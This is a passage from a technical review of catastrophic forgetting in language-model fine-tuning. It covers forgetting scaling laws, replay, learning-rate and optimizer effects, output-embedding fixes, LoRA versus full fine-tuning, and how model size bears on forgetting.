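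Forgetting rises with P in one formula and falls with N in the other. These results are compatible because P is how much of a fixed model the training can adjust, while N is the size of the whole model.

### A worked example

For arXiv papers the constants are A = 1,523, α = 0.74, β = 0.30, B = 544 and E = 0.06. With 30 million tokens, no replay and the smallest model, the calculation is

30,000,000^0.30 ≈ 175

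41,000,000^0.74 ≈ 430,000

1,523 × 175 / 430,000 ≈ 0.62

0.62 + 0.06 = 0.68 nats

A rise of 0.68 nats roughly doubles the model's perplexity on its pretraining text. For the largest model, 1,270,000,000^0.74 is about 5.5 million. This reduces the middle term to 0.049 and the total to 0.11 nats, a 12% rise in perplexity.

Now suppose 1% of the training mix is old text. Then 1 + B × p is 6.44, and 6.44^0.74 is 3.97. Dividing 0.62 by 3.97 gives 0.16, so the smallest model's total rise shrinks from 0.68 to 0.22 nats. The largest model's rise shrinks from 0.11 to 0.07 nats, most of which is the constant E.

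These results are approximate because the published exponents have only two decimal places and the formula raises very large numbers to those powers. Rounding alone could make the middle term wrong by almost a fifth.

The same calculation for other domains, again with 30 million tokens, shows how much the new material matters:

| New text | α | β | B | Rise at 41M weights | Same with 1% replay | Rise at 1.27B weights |
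|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 0.74 | 0.44 | 9,135 | 1.82 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| arXiv papers | 0.74 | 0.30 | 544 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Old books (PG19) | 0.81 | 0.48 | 368 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| GitHub code | 0.61 | 0.33 | 1,512 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia | 0.53 | 0.10 | 287 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| OpenWebText2 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 1,544 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The mathematics problems are the least similar to ordinary web text. They cause by far the most forgetting in the smallest model, and replay helps most with them. Replaying 1% of old text divides the middle term by about 28 for the mathematics problems, compared with 2 for Wikipedia.

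Replay requires little pretraining text. In one run with 1% replay, the model had read only 600,000 tokens of it when it reached its best checkpoint, after about 1,800 steps. Replay had little effect on the fine-tuning loss and could even improve it when new text was scarce. Béthune and colleagues normally replayed pretraining text without repeating it. When they limited the supply for the smallest model, long runs repeated the same passages so often that the model started to overfit them as well, and its pretraining loss rose.

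### How accurate the formula is

The formula's average error is 0.49% of the whole pretraining loss, not of the rise. If the loss after fine-tuning is 3 nats, that error is 0.015 nats, which is about 2% of a rise of 0.68 nats but 13% of a rise of 0.11. A low error is also easy to achieve on this measure, since it was still only 1.05% when the researchers left each model's original loss out of the formula.

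Béthune and colleagues also tested other forms. A formula that adds the effects of data and model size, instead of multiplying them, had an error above 0.82% even though it has an extra constant to fit. Another replaced the replay term with a power of 1 − p, so that the middle term would vanish when all the text was old. It is more natural in that respect, but its error was 0.67%. The multiplicative form fit best of those they tested, but it might not fit best over a much wider range.

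They also tested whether they could predict the results of large runs from small ones. They fitted the formula to models of up to 334 million weights and datasets of up to 3 million tokens, then predicted the results for the two largest models on 9 and 30 million tokens, with an average error of 0.83%. In an easier test, which held back only the largest model and the largest dataset, the average error was 0.73%. Such forecasts could save a lot of computing. The 334-million-weight model took less than half an hour on four processors to reach its best checkpoint with 3 million tokens, while the largest model needed up to seven hours on eight.

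This is good evidence that the formula works a little beyond the data used to fit it. The harder test extended it to models about four times as large and about ten times as much data. But an error of 0.83% on a loss of 3 nats is 0.025 nats, nearly a quarter of the rise in loss the arXiv formula predicts for the largest model on 30 million tokens.

### What the formula counts

D is the size of the dataset in tokens, regardless of how many times the model reads them, and the formula has no term for the number of steps. Over 12,000 steps, the smallest model processed about 393 million tokens. With the 300,000-token dataset, it would have read every token about 1,300 times, but D would still be 300,000.

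This is possible because Béthune and colleagues always measured forgetting at the best fine-tuning checkpoint. Pretraining loss kept rising after that point, so a developer who kept training on the same data would see more forgetting than the formula predicts. The formula also doesn't describe how forgetting develops during a run. Kalajdzievski's formula is more useful for that because it tracks forgetting step by step, although only for 210 steps.

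The constant E reflects the learning rate more than the new material. Pretraining ended with the learning rate at one-hundredth of its peak, and fine-tuning restarted it at one-thirtieth, more than three times higher. The low learning rate at the end of pretraining lowers the model's loss. The researchers explain that training at the higher rate undoes some of this benefit, even if all the text comes from the pretraining data. That would also explain why E is nearly the same in every domain. For the largest model on arXiv papers, E makes up more than half of the predicted rise, so the new text accounts for less than half.

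The effect of model size is also hard to isolate, because the larger models were pretrained on more tokens and with a lower learning rate. The peak rate was 0.001 for the three smaller models and 0.0003 for the two larger ones. Fine-tuning used one-thirtieth of the peak, so the larger models took smaller steps there too. The lower learning rate could explain some of the apparent protection from size in the formula. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the formula still predicted the larger models fairly well when fitted only to the three smaller ones, which shared a learning rate.

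### Later laws

Nobody seems to have closely replicated either law. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) applies the formula by Béthune and colleagues, without the replay term, to models fine-tuned with adapters. But it takes the equation's form from earlier work, so it adds little evidence that the form is right.

The most complete later law differs from it in almost every respect. Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, trained models on general web text and then on new corpora, such as a collection of knowledge-rich text or legal documents. They compare the loss on the old text with what it would have been if the model had continued training on that text for the same time. The gap between the two follows

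gap = M × [1 − (1 + k × S)^−q]

where M, k and q are constants and S is the sum of the learning rates used at every step since the switch. A thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.0002 give S = 0.2, and so do two thousand steps at half that rate. The gap is zero at the start, rises quickly and then levels off at M.

The full formula for the loss on old text adds this gap to the curve the model would have followed if it had kept training on that text, including the drop in loss when the learning rate decreases. The formula accounts for more than 99% of the variation in this loss across training runs. Because the curve for continued training keeps falling, the loss on old text doesn't have to rise forever. Wang and colleagues describe cases in which it rises, then falls, and may end up lower than it started. This can happen if the model had little pretraining or if the new text is similar to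 the old. If the model is well trained and the new text is very different, the loss never returns to its starting value.

The law by Wang and colleagues therefore has a ceiling, like Kalajdzievski's. Kalajdzievski's formula levels off because the model runs out of things to learn, whereas in the formula by Wang and colleagues, the loss on old text approaches what it would have been if the model had trained on the new corpus from the beginning. This limit seems more plausible for long runs, since a model trained only on legal documents would still know a lot of English.

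Forgetting can slow down without having a ceiling. *FOREVER* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on a sequence of tasks and found that the loss on earlier tasks rose about seven times faster at the start of training on a new task than later. This result is consistent with both a curve that levels off and a power law that keeps rising ever more slowly, and telling them apart requires much longer runs.

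The studies also disagree about model size. Wang and colleagues found nearly the same gap in models of 106 million, 594 million and 1.7 billion weights, while the arXiv exponent from Béthune and colleagues would make the middle term about eight times smaller over that range. Possible reasons are that Wang and colleagues used the same peak learning rate for every size, measured the gap throughout training instead of at the best checkpoint, and trained on batches of about 4 million tokens instead of repeating small datasets many times. They also warn that their models were much smaller than those in general use.

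The contrast is even greater for replay. In the formula by Wang and colleagues, the gap is proportional to 1 − e^(−3.24 × share of new text). Replacing half of the new text with old text shrinks the gap by about 17%, and replacing 1% shrinks it by only about 0.1%. In the arXiv formula by Béthune and colleagues, 1% replay removes three-quarters of the middle term. The formula by Wang and colleagues may be a poor guide to very small shares of old text, because an exponential of this kind can't produce a sudden benefit from the first few old examples. Another possible explanation is that a little replay works best against the kind of drift that comes from repeating a small dataset.

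*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that adding more replay keeps helping. It trained models on English, then French, then German. For a model of 99 million weights, the final loss on English was 4.70 nats without replay, 4.03 with 25% replay and 3.60 with 50%. For a model of 560 million weights, it was 4.20 without replay and 3.53 with 25%, so 25% replay lowered the loss by 0.67 nats at both sizes. The study fits an inverse power law to the loss after training, averaged over the three languages. This isn't quite a law for forgetting, because a larger model would have a lower loss even if it forgot just as much.

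In the full formula by Wang and colleagues, the loss on old text depends on the amount of both pretraining and later training, but the gap itself is the same however long pretraining lasted. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, found that the length of pretraining does affect how much a model gains from later training. Their formula, based on more than 450 training runs, predicts the loss on the new text:

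loss on new text = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ × log D₁) + E

D₁ is the number of tokens in the first stage and D₂ the number in the second. The term with log D₁ means that the longer the first stage lasted, the less the model gains from each further increase in second-stage training. Liew and Kato suggest that earlier work on fine-tuning, including Béthune and colleagues' study, may have missed this effect because it used fewer tokens. They measured performance only on the new text, so their formula doesn't show whether slower learning goes along with slower forgetting.

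### Averages and single facts

Even an accurate law for average loss may not help much in predicting which facts a model will forget, because unpredictable gains and losses on individual facts can cancel out in the average. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tried to predict forgetting of individual facts in models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. For each fact they tracked the margin, the difference in log-probability between the right answer and the strongest wrong one. A fact counts as forgotten when its margin falls below zero.

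Su and Zhang changed the weights slightly in several directions, measured how each margin responded, and used these measurements to predict the effect of other small changes. The predicted and actual effects had correlations between 0.974 and 0.998. But when they used the same method to predict forgetting over a fine-tuning run, five predictions they had registered in advance all failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest one they had used to check the method, which was too far from the starting point for the measurements there to predict what would happen.

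They had more success with the less ambitious goal of putting an upper limit on the chance that a run would make the model forget a particular fact. A simple version, which assumed that each margin would respond to weight changes in the same way throughout the run, failed in 14 of 112 experimental conditions. A stricter version also measured how much the response changed during a trial run, and gave a guarantee only if that change was smaller than the margin's distance from the level at which the fact was at risk of being forgotten. This version held in all 112 conditions but covered fewer facts. The runs were also short, mostly 40 steps.

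### Other ways to count the amount of training

A forgetting law may work better if it uses how far training moves the model rather than the number of steps or tokens. *RL's Razor* (2025) relates forgetting to the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. A quadratic curve accounts for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy experiment and 71% in language models. Such a law can cover training methods that change the model by very different amounts per token, but a developer can't use it to forecast forgetting without first knowing the KL divergence the run will produce.

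The summed learning rate used by Wang and colleagues is easier to calculate in advance, but it may predict only part of the forgetting. In experiments with an artificial language, Luo and colleagues found that the time a model took to stop using the dropped rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time it took to lose its internal representation of those rules was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate would therefore double the number of steps the model took to stop using the rules and quadruple the number it took to lose the representation.

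Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to how the updates accumulate. The new data consistently push the model away from the dropped rules, so these updates add up. The representation fades through random noise in the updates, which partly cancels out and so moves the weights much more slowly. If this also holds for large language models, two runs with the same summed learning rate could suppress a behavior equally but erase different amounts of the underlying ability.

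## Learning rate, number of steps and distance moved in the weights

Training on the same number of tokens can cause mild or severe forgetting, depending on how far the updates move the weights. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million weights, on 40 million tokens of Korean at five learning rates. They measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on English text and code.

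| Learning rate | Forgetting |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.49 nats |
| 0.00003 | 1.45 nats |
| 0.0001 | 2.07 nats |
| 0.0003 | 3.11 nats |
| 0.001 | 5.23 nats |

Pythia's pretraining covered about 300 billion tokens, so the token ratio was about 0.00013 in every run. Yet the highest learning rate caused more than ten times as much forgetting as the lowest, enough to multiply perplexity by almost 190.

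### From distance to forgetting

A simple approximation shows why distance matters. Take a single weight with a pretrained value of w. If later training changes it by a small amount d, the pretraining loss becomes roughly

loss(w + d) ≈ loss(w) + slope × d + ½ × curvature × d²

The slope is the gradient for that weight, and the curvature is how quickly the slope changes. Pretraining moves the weight downhill for a very long time, so the slope should be close to zero by the end, which leaves only the last term.

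The same reasoning works for all the weights together. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, write the changes to the weights as a vector Δ and the second derivatives of the pretraining loss as a matrix H. Without the slope term, the result is

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × ΔᵀHΔ = ½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ

Here ‖Δ‖ is the distance moved, the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. The curvature in the direction of the move is κ = ΔᵀHΔ / ‖Δ‖².

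If the curvature is 2, moving the weights a distance of 0.1 raises the loss by ½ × 0.01 × 2, or 0.01 nats. Moving them 0.2 raises it by 0.04 nats, so doubling the distance quadruples the forgetting. Direction can matter even more. If the curvature is 100 along one weight and 1 along another, moving the first by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 nats, compared with 0.005 nats for the second.

Watts and colleagues tested whether models forget less when the loss is flatter around their pretrained weights. They pretrained models with 60 million weights using either the standard AdamW optimizer or sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights where the loss stays low even after small changes to them. They then fine-tuned the models on code until they reached the same fine-tuning loss. Pretraining loss rose by about 0.5 nats in the AdamW model but only 0.1 in the sharpness-aware model. The approximation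 predicts this difference if sharpness-aware minimization lowers curvature in the directions that fine-tuning moves the weights. Longer pretraining with AdamW made models more sensitive to later changes.

### When the approximation fails

The formula is least reliable when the weights move far. *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (2023) gives the full expansion, in which the terms the formula leaves out grow with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance multiplies the error by about eight. The curvature at the starting point may also be a poor predictor of the loss far away.

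The slope of the pretraining loss at the pretrained weights may not be zero either, especially if pretraining stopped early or ended at a high learning rate. Forgetting then has a part that grows in proportion to the distance moved in the weights, and a move down the slope can even lower the pretraining loss.

The relevant curvature is also hard to know in advance. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) uses the largest curvature in any direction to set an upper bound on forgetting. But *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) found that networks trained on the same first task forgot very different amounts depending on the second task. Curvature in the direction the weights move can account for such differences, but researchers don't know that direction until they start training on the new task.

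The Korean runs suggest that large language models can leave the quadratic range quickly. If the quadratic approximation held and distance were proportional to the learning rate, tripling the rate from 0.00001 to 0.00003 would have multiplied forgetting by nine. Instead, forgetting roughly tripled, and raising the rate tenfold from 0.0001 to 0.001 multiplied it by only 2.5. Either the approximation no longer held, or the distance grew by a smaller factor than the learning rate. The formula is useful for identifying what affects forgetting, but it does not forecast severe forgetting well.

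### What sets the distance

The distance the weights move depends on the size of each step, the number of steps and how consistent their directions are. With the Adam family of optimizers, a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by roughly the learning rate at every step. At a rate of 0.00001, it would move 0.1 in 10,000 steps. If the steps went up or down at random, they would mostly cancel, and the typical distance would be 0.00001 × √10,000, or 0.001. If forgetting grows with the square of the distance, the steady movement would cause 10,000 times as much forgetting at equal curvature.

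The number of training steps is the number of tokens divided by the tokens per batch. Forty million tokens make 1,000 steps in batches of 40,000 but only 100 steps in batches of 400,000. At the same learning rate, the larger batches would cut the distance the weights move tenfold if the steps all pointed in the same direction, and about threefold if their directions were random. Developers often raise the learning rate along with the batch size, which offsets some of the difference.

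Wang and colleagues replaced the step count in their law with the sum of the learning rates over all steps, because schedules with a smaller sum changed the loss on old text less. Their formula is nearly linear when the sum is small, so doubling the sum at first roughly doubles forgetting instead of quadrupling it. This may be because many steps cancel, so the squared distance the weights move grows in proportion to the number of steps.

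Lowering the learning rate reduces forgetting only up to a point if the model still has to learn the same amount. In the English-to-Spanish runs by Marek and colleagues, halving an already low rate doubled the number of steps needed to reach the same Spanish loss and did not reduce forgetting further. The model presumably followed much the same path more slowly and ended up about as far from its starting weights. Higher rates caused additional forgetting.

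### Raising the learning rate again

Most pretraining runs end with a low learning rate, so developers who want a model to learn from a large new corpus usually raise it again, which researchers call re-warming. In *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023), Gupta, Thérien and colleagues tested re-warming by continuing to train a 410-million-weight Pythia model on SlimPajama, a collection of 297 billion tokens that partly overlaps with the model's original corpus, the Pile. Each increase in the peak learning rate, from 0.00015 to 0.0003 to 0.0006, improved results on the new text and worsened them on the old. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same trade-off.

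Gupta and colleagues warmed up the learning rate over 0%, 0.5%, 1% or 2% of the new data and saw little lasting difference, although starting at the full rate caused a brief spike in loss. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) explains that the warm-up is such a small part of the run that changing its length barely affects the summed learning rate.

Gupta and colleagues also re-warmed the model on the Pile itself, with no new kind of text, and the loss on the Pile still rose. It later fell, but the model didn't fully recover within the experiment's 50 billion tokens. So new material doesn't account for all of the rise in pretraining loss after a change of corpus. The constant term in the formula by Béthune and colleagues also suggests this.

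Some of this rise disappears when the learning rate falls again. Han and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on Korean with a peak learning rate of 0.00003. After 40 million tokens, forgetting was 0.11 nats in a run that ended there with its learning rate decayed, but 0.24 nats in a run scheduled to last 160 million tokens. Researchers who compare a checkpoint from the middle of one run with the final checkpoint of another may mistake this partly temporary difference for a lasting one.

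### Choosing a learning rate

Béthune and colleagues tried several constant learning rates when fine-tuning their largest model on arXiv papers. With too low a rate, the model might not reach its best fine-tuning loss in a reasonable time, and with too high a rate, the pretraining loss got worse. They settled on roughly the rate reached 90% of the way through pretraining, so their forgetting law applies to that choice of rate.

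In *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026) tried to predict good learning rates and batch sizes before a run. They trained models with 100 million and 500 million active weights at different learning rates and batch sizes, then looked for the combination that reached each loss with the least compute. As the amount of compute grew, the best learning rate fell and the best batch size rose.

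To apply this to an existing model, they convert its initial loss on the new data into an equivalent amount of earlier computing:

C_pre = [α / (L_start − L₀)]^(1/γ)

L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and α and γ are fitted constants. Adding the compute planned for the new run gives the total budget, which determines the recommended settings.

For an 8-billion-weight model and 55 billion tokens, the method's recommended learning rate was 0.00005. At that rate the model averaged 51.3 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 51.0 at 0.00003 and 47.6 at 0.0005. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the highest rate caused catastrophic forgetting. That is plausible, but 82% of the new corpus was general web text, and an average over many abilities can't distinguish forgetting from a failure to learn. The laws were designed for efficient learning and have no term for forgetting.

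Another approach changes the learning rate during the run. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, show that, under certain assumptions, the gradient can be no larger than a constant times the square root of the loss on the current batch. This limits how far one step can move the model, and so how much it can forget:

forgetting in one step ≤ C₁ × η × √loss + C₂ × η² × loss

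where η is the learning rate and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The bound has a linear term because it doesn't assume that the slope of the old loss is zero. Their method, FINCH, keeps the main term steady by making the learning rate inversely proportional to √loss. A batch with a loss of 4 nats gets half the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 1, unless the rate reaches a fixed maximum.

To test FINCH, researchers taught models facts about 200 invented authors. Accuracy before training was 53.5% for Qwen3-4B and 52.8% for Llama-3-8B. The table shows accuracy after training and the average change, in percentage points, on four general benchmarks.

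| Method | Qwen: new facts | Qwen: old abilities | Llama: new facts | Llama: old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

A small learning rate throughout training protected old abilities, but the models gained much less new knowledge. FINCH avoided most of this trade-off, reducing forgetting by 93% on average across three kinds of task. Losses in some abilities may be larger than these averages suggest. The proof is for plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, which rescales the gradients, so the results are better evidence for the schedule than for the explanation.

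### Different optimizers

The optimizer affects how far and in which direction the weights move. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) fine-tuned models pretrained with AdamW, keeping the schedule and number of steps the same. Methods based on Muon, a newer optimizer that spreads each update more evenly across a weight matrix, caused about 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW in one model and 2.1 times in another. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), full fine-tuning with Muon on mathematics and code moved the weights 5.6 to 7.4 times as far as Adam did, measured by the change in their direction.

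*Optimizer-Model Consistency* pretrained small models with each optimizer and found that fine-tuning with the same optimizer used in pretraining gave the best balance of learning and forgetting. Muon therefore doesn't necessarily cause more forgetting in general.

Distance can also be misleading when comparing optimizers. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), Muon changed the weights more than AdamW in total but less in the most affected direction. At the same learning rate, AdamW changed the model's predictions more, as measured by KL divergence.

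### Tokens missing from the new text

Han and colleagues traced much of the forgetting in their experiments to the output embeddings, which are rows of weights, one for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies each row by h, its internal representation of the text so far, to get a score for that token, then turns the scores into probabilities.

If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient for that token's row of the output matrix is (p − 1)h when the token comes next and ph when it doesn't, where h is the final hidden state. A token missing from the new corpus gets only the ph gradients. Each of these is tiny, but they consistently push the token's probability down.

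Adam turns this weak push into a large movement. Its step is

learning rate × average gradient / (typical gradient size + ε)

where ε is a small constant, normally 0.00000001. Suppose a weight always has a gradient of 0.00000005. Dividing by the typical size almost cancels out how small this is, so the weight moves by 83% of the learning rate at every step. With ε raised to 0.0001, it moves by only 0.05%. A weight with consistent gradients of 0.00005 still moves by a third of the learning rate.

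Han and colleagues investigated where forgetting occurred by freezing different groups of weights during training on Korean. Freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five models without reducing what they learned. Freezing the corresponding input embeddings had almost no effect.

They then raised ε to 0.0001 for the output embeddings alone, which reduced forgetting by 39.4% to 67.9% in seven models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, forgetting fell from 0.63 to 0.20 nats, while learning improved by 5%. In a separate test with mathematical text, a higher ε also reduced Pythia-6.9B's drop on five benchmarks from 3.2 points to 0.5.

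The headline range is somewhat optimistic for the 410-million-weight model. Its 43.8% reduction comes from three runs, but the average over six runs was 32.7%, with 7% less learning. The fix also does much less when the new text uses familiar vocabulary. On Alpaca, a set of English instructions, it removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting, because most of the forgetting occurred in other parts of the model. The fix has to be in place during training, since the edits that Han and colleagues tried afterwards recovered less than 5%.

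### Are tokens the cause?

More tokens usually mean more forgetting when everything else stays the same. When Han and colleagues trained Pythia-410M on code at a learning rate of 0.0001, forgetting rose about fourfold, from 0.32 nats after 40 million tokens to 1.27 after 400 million. But with 40 million tokens, raising the learning rate only 3.3-fold, from 0.00003 to 0.0001, also increased forgetting about fourfold, from 0.08 to 0.32 nats.

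*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) varied when models trained on mathematical tokens, while keeping the number of those tokens and the total training fixed. Models generally had a higher loss on the old text when the mathematics was saved for the end than when it was mixed with old text over a longer period. For performance on mathematics, mixing worked better if the learning rate fell throughout the run, while saving the mathematics for the end worked better if the rate stayed constant.

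The number of training tokens is a rough proxy for the weight changes that cause forgetting. An overwriting ratio measured in tokens might hold only for a particular learning-rate schedule, batch size, optimizer and corpus. A run with ten times as many tokens but a much lower learning rate might preserve more of the original behavior.

### Adapters and full fine-tuning

If moving the weights causes forgetting, restricting their movement with a low-rank adapter (LoRA) might reduce it. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B. They used up to 20 billion tokens for continued pretraining and repeated smaller instruction datasets up to 16 times. The scores below are averages on three tests of common sense and science after training, so higher scores mean less forgetting.

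| New material | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 0.545 | 0.617 (rank 256) |
| Code, instructions | 0.414 | 0.509 (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 0.613 | 0.616 (rank 256) |
| Mathematics, instructions | 0.559 | 0.567 (rank 256) |

Training on the code instructions caused more forgetting than training on 20 billion tokens of code, though even 16 passes through the instructions came to only about 1.2 billion tokens. LoRA caused much less forgetting than full fine-tuning on code and slightly less on mathematics, but models trained with it often learned less. After continued pretraining on code, the best LoRA model solved 22% of a set of programming problems, compared with 26% for full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA can offer the better balance for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics.

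LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning in comparisons that used each method's best learning rate for the new task. At other learning rates, the result can reverse. For every LoRA checkpoint in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, there was a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. A developer can often limit forgetting as well as an adapter does just by lowering the learning rate in full fine-tuning.

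Other tests give mixed results, partly because few of them compare models that have learned the same amount. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), a small model trained on a series of tasks forgot 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but its final average accuracy was lower with LoRA (59.5% compared with 64.5%). *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared runs that had learned almost the same number of answers and found almost no difference in forgetting. On MMLU, both methods gained 168 answers, while full fine-tuning lost 188 and LoRA lost 176. On a medical test, LoRA lost slightly more than full fine-tuning.

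*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six adapter methods and found that plain LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. Increasing LoRA's rank tends to increase forgetting, as *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also found.

Part of the reason LoRA limits forgetting may be that it normally keeps the output embeddings frozen. When Han and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Korean this way, forgetting was 0.12 nats. Unfreezing the output embeddings raised it to 2.82 nats, and raising ε for them brought it back down to 0.25. In TinyLlama, unfreezing the output embeddings increased forgetting 16-fold. Low rank still mattered, because freezing the output embeddings without an adapter led to 5.13 nats of forgetting in TinyLlama at the same high learning rate. At a tenth of that rate, forgetting was only 0.19 nats.

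## Whether larger models and longer pretraining protect what was learned

A larger model doesn't always forget less than a smaller one, and longer pretraining can make a model more fragile. The effects of model size and pretraining length are easy to confuse because developers usually pretrain larger models on more text. Experiments that vary only one of them give the clearest results, but most of those experiments used very small models.

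### Larger models have more to lose

In the widely cited paper *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that larger models forgot more. They trained models from the multilingual BLOOMZ family on five tasks in a row, such as simplifying text and writing headlines. After each task, they measured what share of its original score each model had lost on general benchmarks. On MMLU, the loss averaged 9.5% over the five stages for the model with 1.1 billion weights and 18.4% for the one with 7.1 billion.

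The scores before the first task and after the last one suggest a simple explanation:

| BLOOMZ weights | MMLU before | MMLU after | Reading before | Reading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2% | 23.8% | 36.8% | 27.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7% | 24.5% | 42.7% | 30.1% |
| 3 billion | 30.0% | 24.3% | 48.3% | 31.4% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1% | 25.6% | 48.8% | 33.1% |

All four models ended close to 25% on MMLU, the score expected from random guessing. The smallest model started barely above that, so it had little to forget. The researchers also suggest that starting ability may explain the result.

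The reading tests also have four answer options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The largest model's score fell by 15.7 points and the smallest model's by 9.5, but the largest lost a smaller share of its lead over random guessing. It kept about a third of that lead, while the smallest kept a fifth.

In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) reached the opposite conclusion, mainly from image classifiers. They pretrained networks on about 14 million labeled images, fine-tuned them to recognize five kinds of object, and then fine-tuned them on five other kinds. While learning the second set, a network with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first, and one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent. Both networks had learned the first set to at least 95% accuracy, so starting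 accuracy can't explain this difference.

That experiment measured forgetting of a task the networks learned after pretraining. They forgot much more of the pretraining task, and the effect of size again depended on the measure. After fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers, the smallest network of one design fell from 27.2% to 0.9% accuracy on the pretraining task, while the largest fell from 47.7% to 30.2%. In another design, the smallest and largest networks both lost over 99% of their accuracy, and the largest lost more points only because it had started higher.

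Ramasesh and colleagues also ran a small test on language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion weights, training them on film reviews and then on Wikipedia. The best combined performance on both datasets improved with model size. This is weaker evidence that larger models forget less, because they usually predict text better anyway.

### Newer results on size

Later studies of language models still disagree. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model forgot much less than the 0.5-billion version about language pairs missing from the fine-tuning data. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found more forgetting in larger models, and suggests that size may help only when the new dataset is large, as in continued pretraining. *CapTrack* (2026) grouped models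 from several families by size and found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting for most abilities. One exception was citation-related behavior, where smaller models lost more.

Some of the disagreement may come from the learning rate. The BLOOMZ experiment used the same rate for all four model sizes. If the square-root rule that K2-Horizon's developers found for pretraining also applies to fine-tuning, the best rate for the largest BLOOMZ model would be about 2.5 times lower than for the smallest. A shared rate could then change the largest model's weights too much. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found severe forgetting even in a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, but other training settings gave similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting.

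A model's earlier fine-tuning can matter more than its size. Luo, Yang and colleagues also tested LLaMA-7B and Alpaca-7B, which is the same model after fine-tuning on 52,000 varied instructions. After the five tasks, LLaMA's MMLU score had fallen from 37.3% to 24.1%, while Alpaca's had fallen from 39.3% to 29.9%. Alpaca may have forgotten less partly because the new tasks used the same prompt template as its earlier training, which left it less to adjust to.

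A fairer test of size compares models that start with the same ability. In one of their English-to-Spanish comparisons, Marek and colleagues pretrained models of different sizes to the same English loss, and the larger ones forgot less English. The pattern also held for mathematical text, although replay reduced forgetting much more than size did. These results agree with the forgetting law by Béthune and colleagues, in which larger models forget less. However, a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so the larger models in this comparison also had shorter pretraining.

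### Lazy training and feature learning

Researchers have also disagreed about whether width, the number of units in each layer, reduces forgetting. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) found that wider networks forget much less, but later work found that this benefit disappeared when the networks trained for longer.

Graldi and colleagues explain both results by how much training changes a network's features, the internal representations it computes from an input. In lazy training, the features hardly change, and the network learns mostly by combining them differently. Feature learning, sometimes called rich training, changes the features themselves, which can damage those that earlier tasks depend on.

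In their setup, the change in the features is roughly proportional to

γ / √N

where N is the width and γ is a number that divides the network's output. If γ stays at 1, widening the layers from 64 to 4,096 units makes the change eight times smaller, so training becomes lazier. If γ grows in proportion to √N, the change stays the same at every width.

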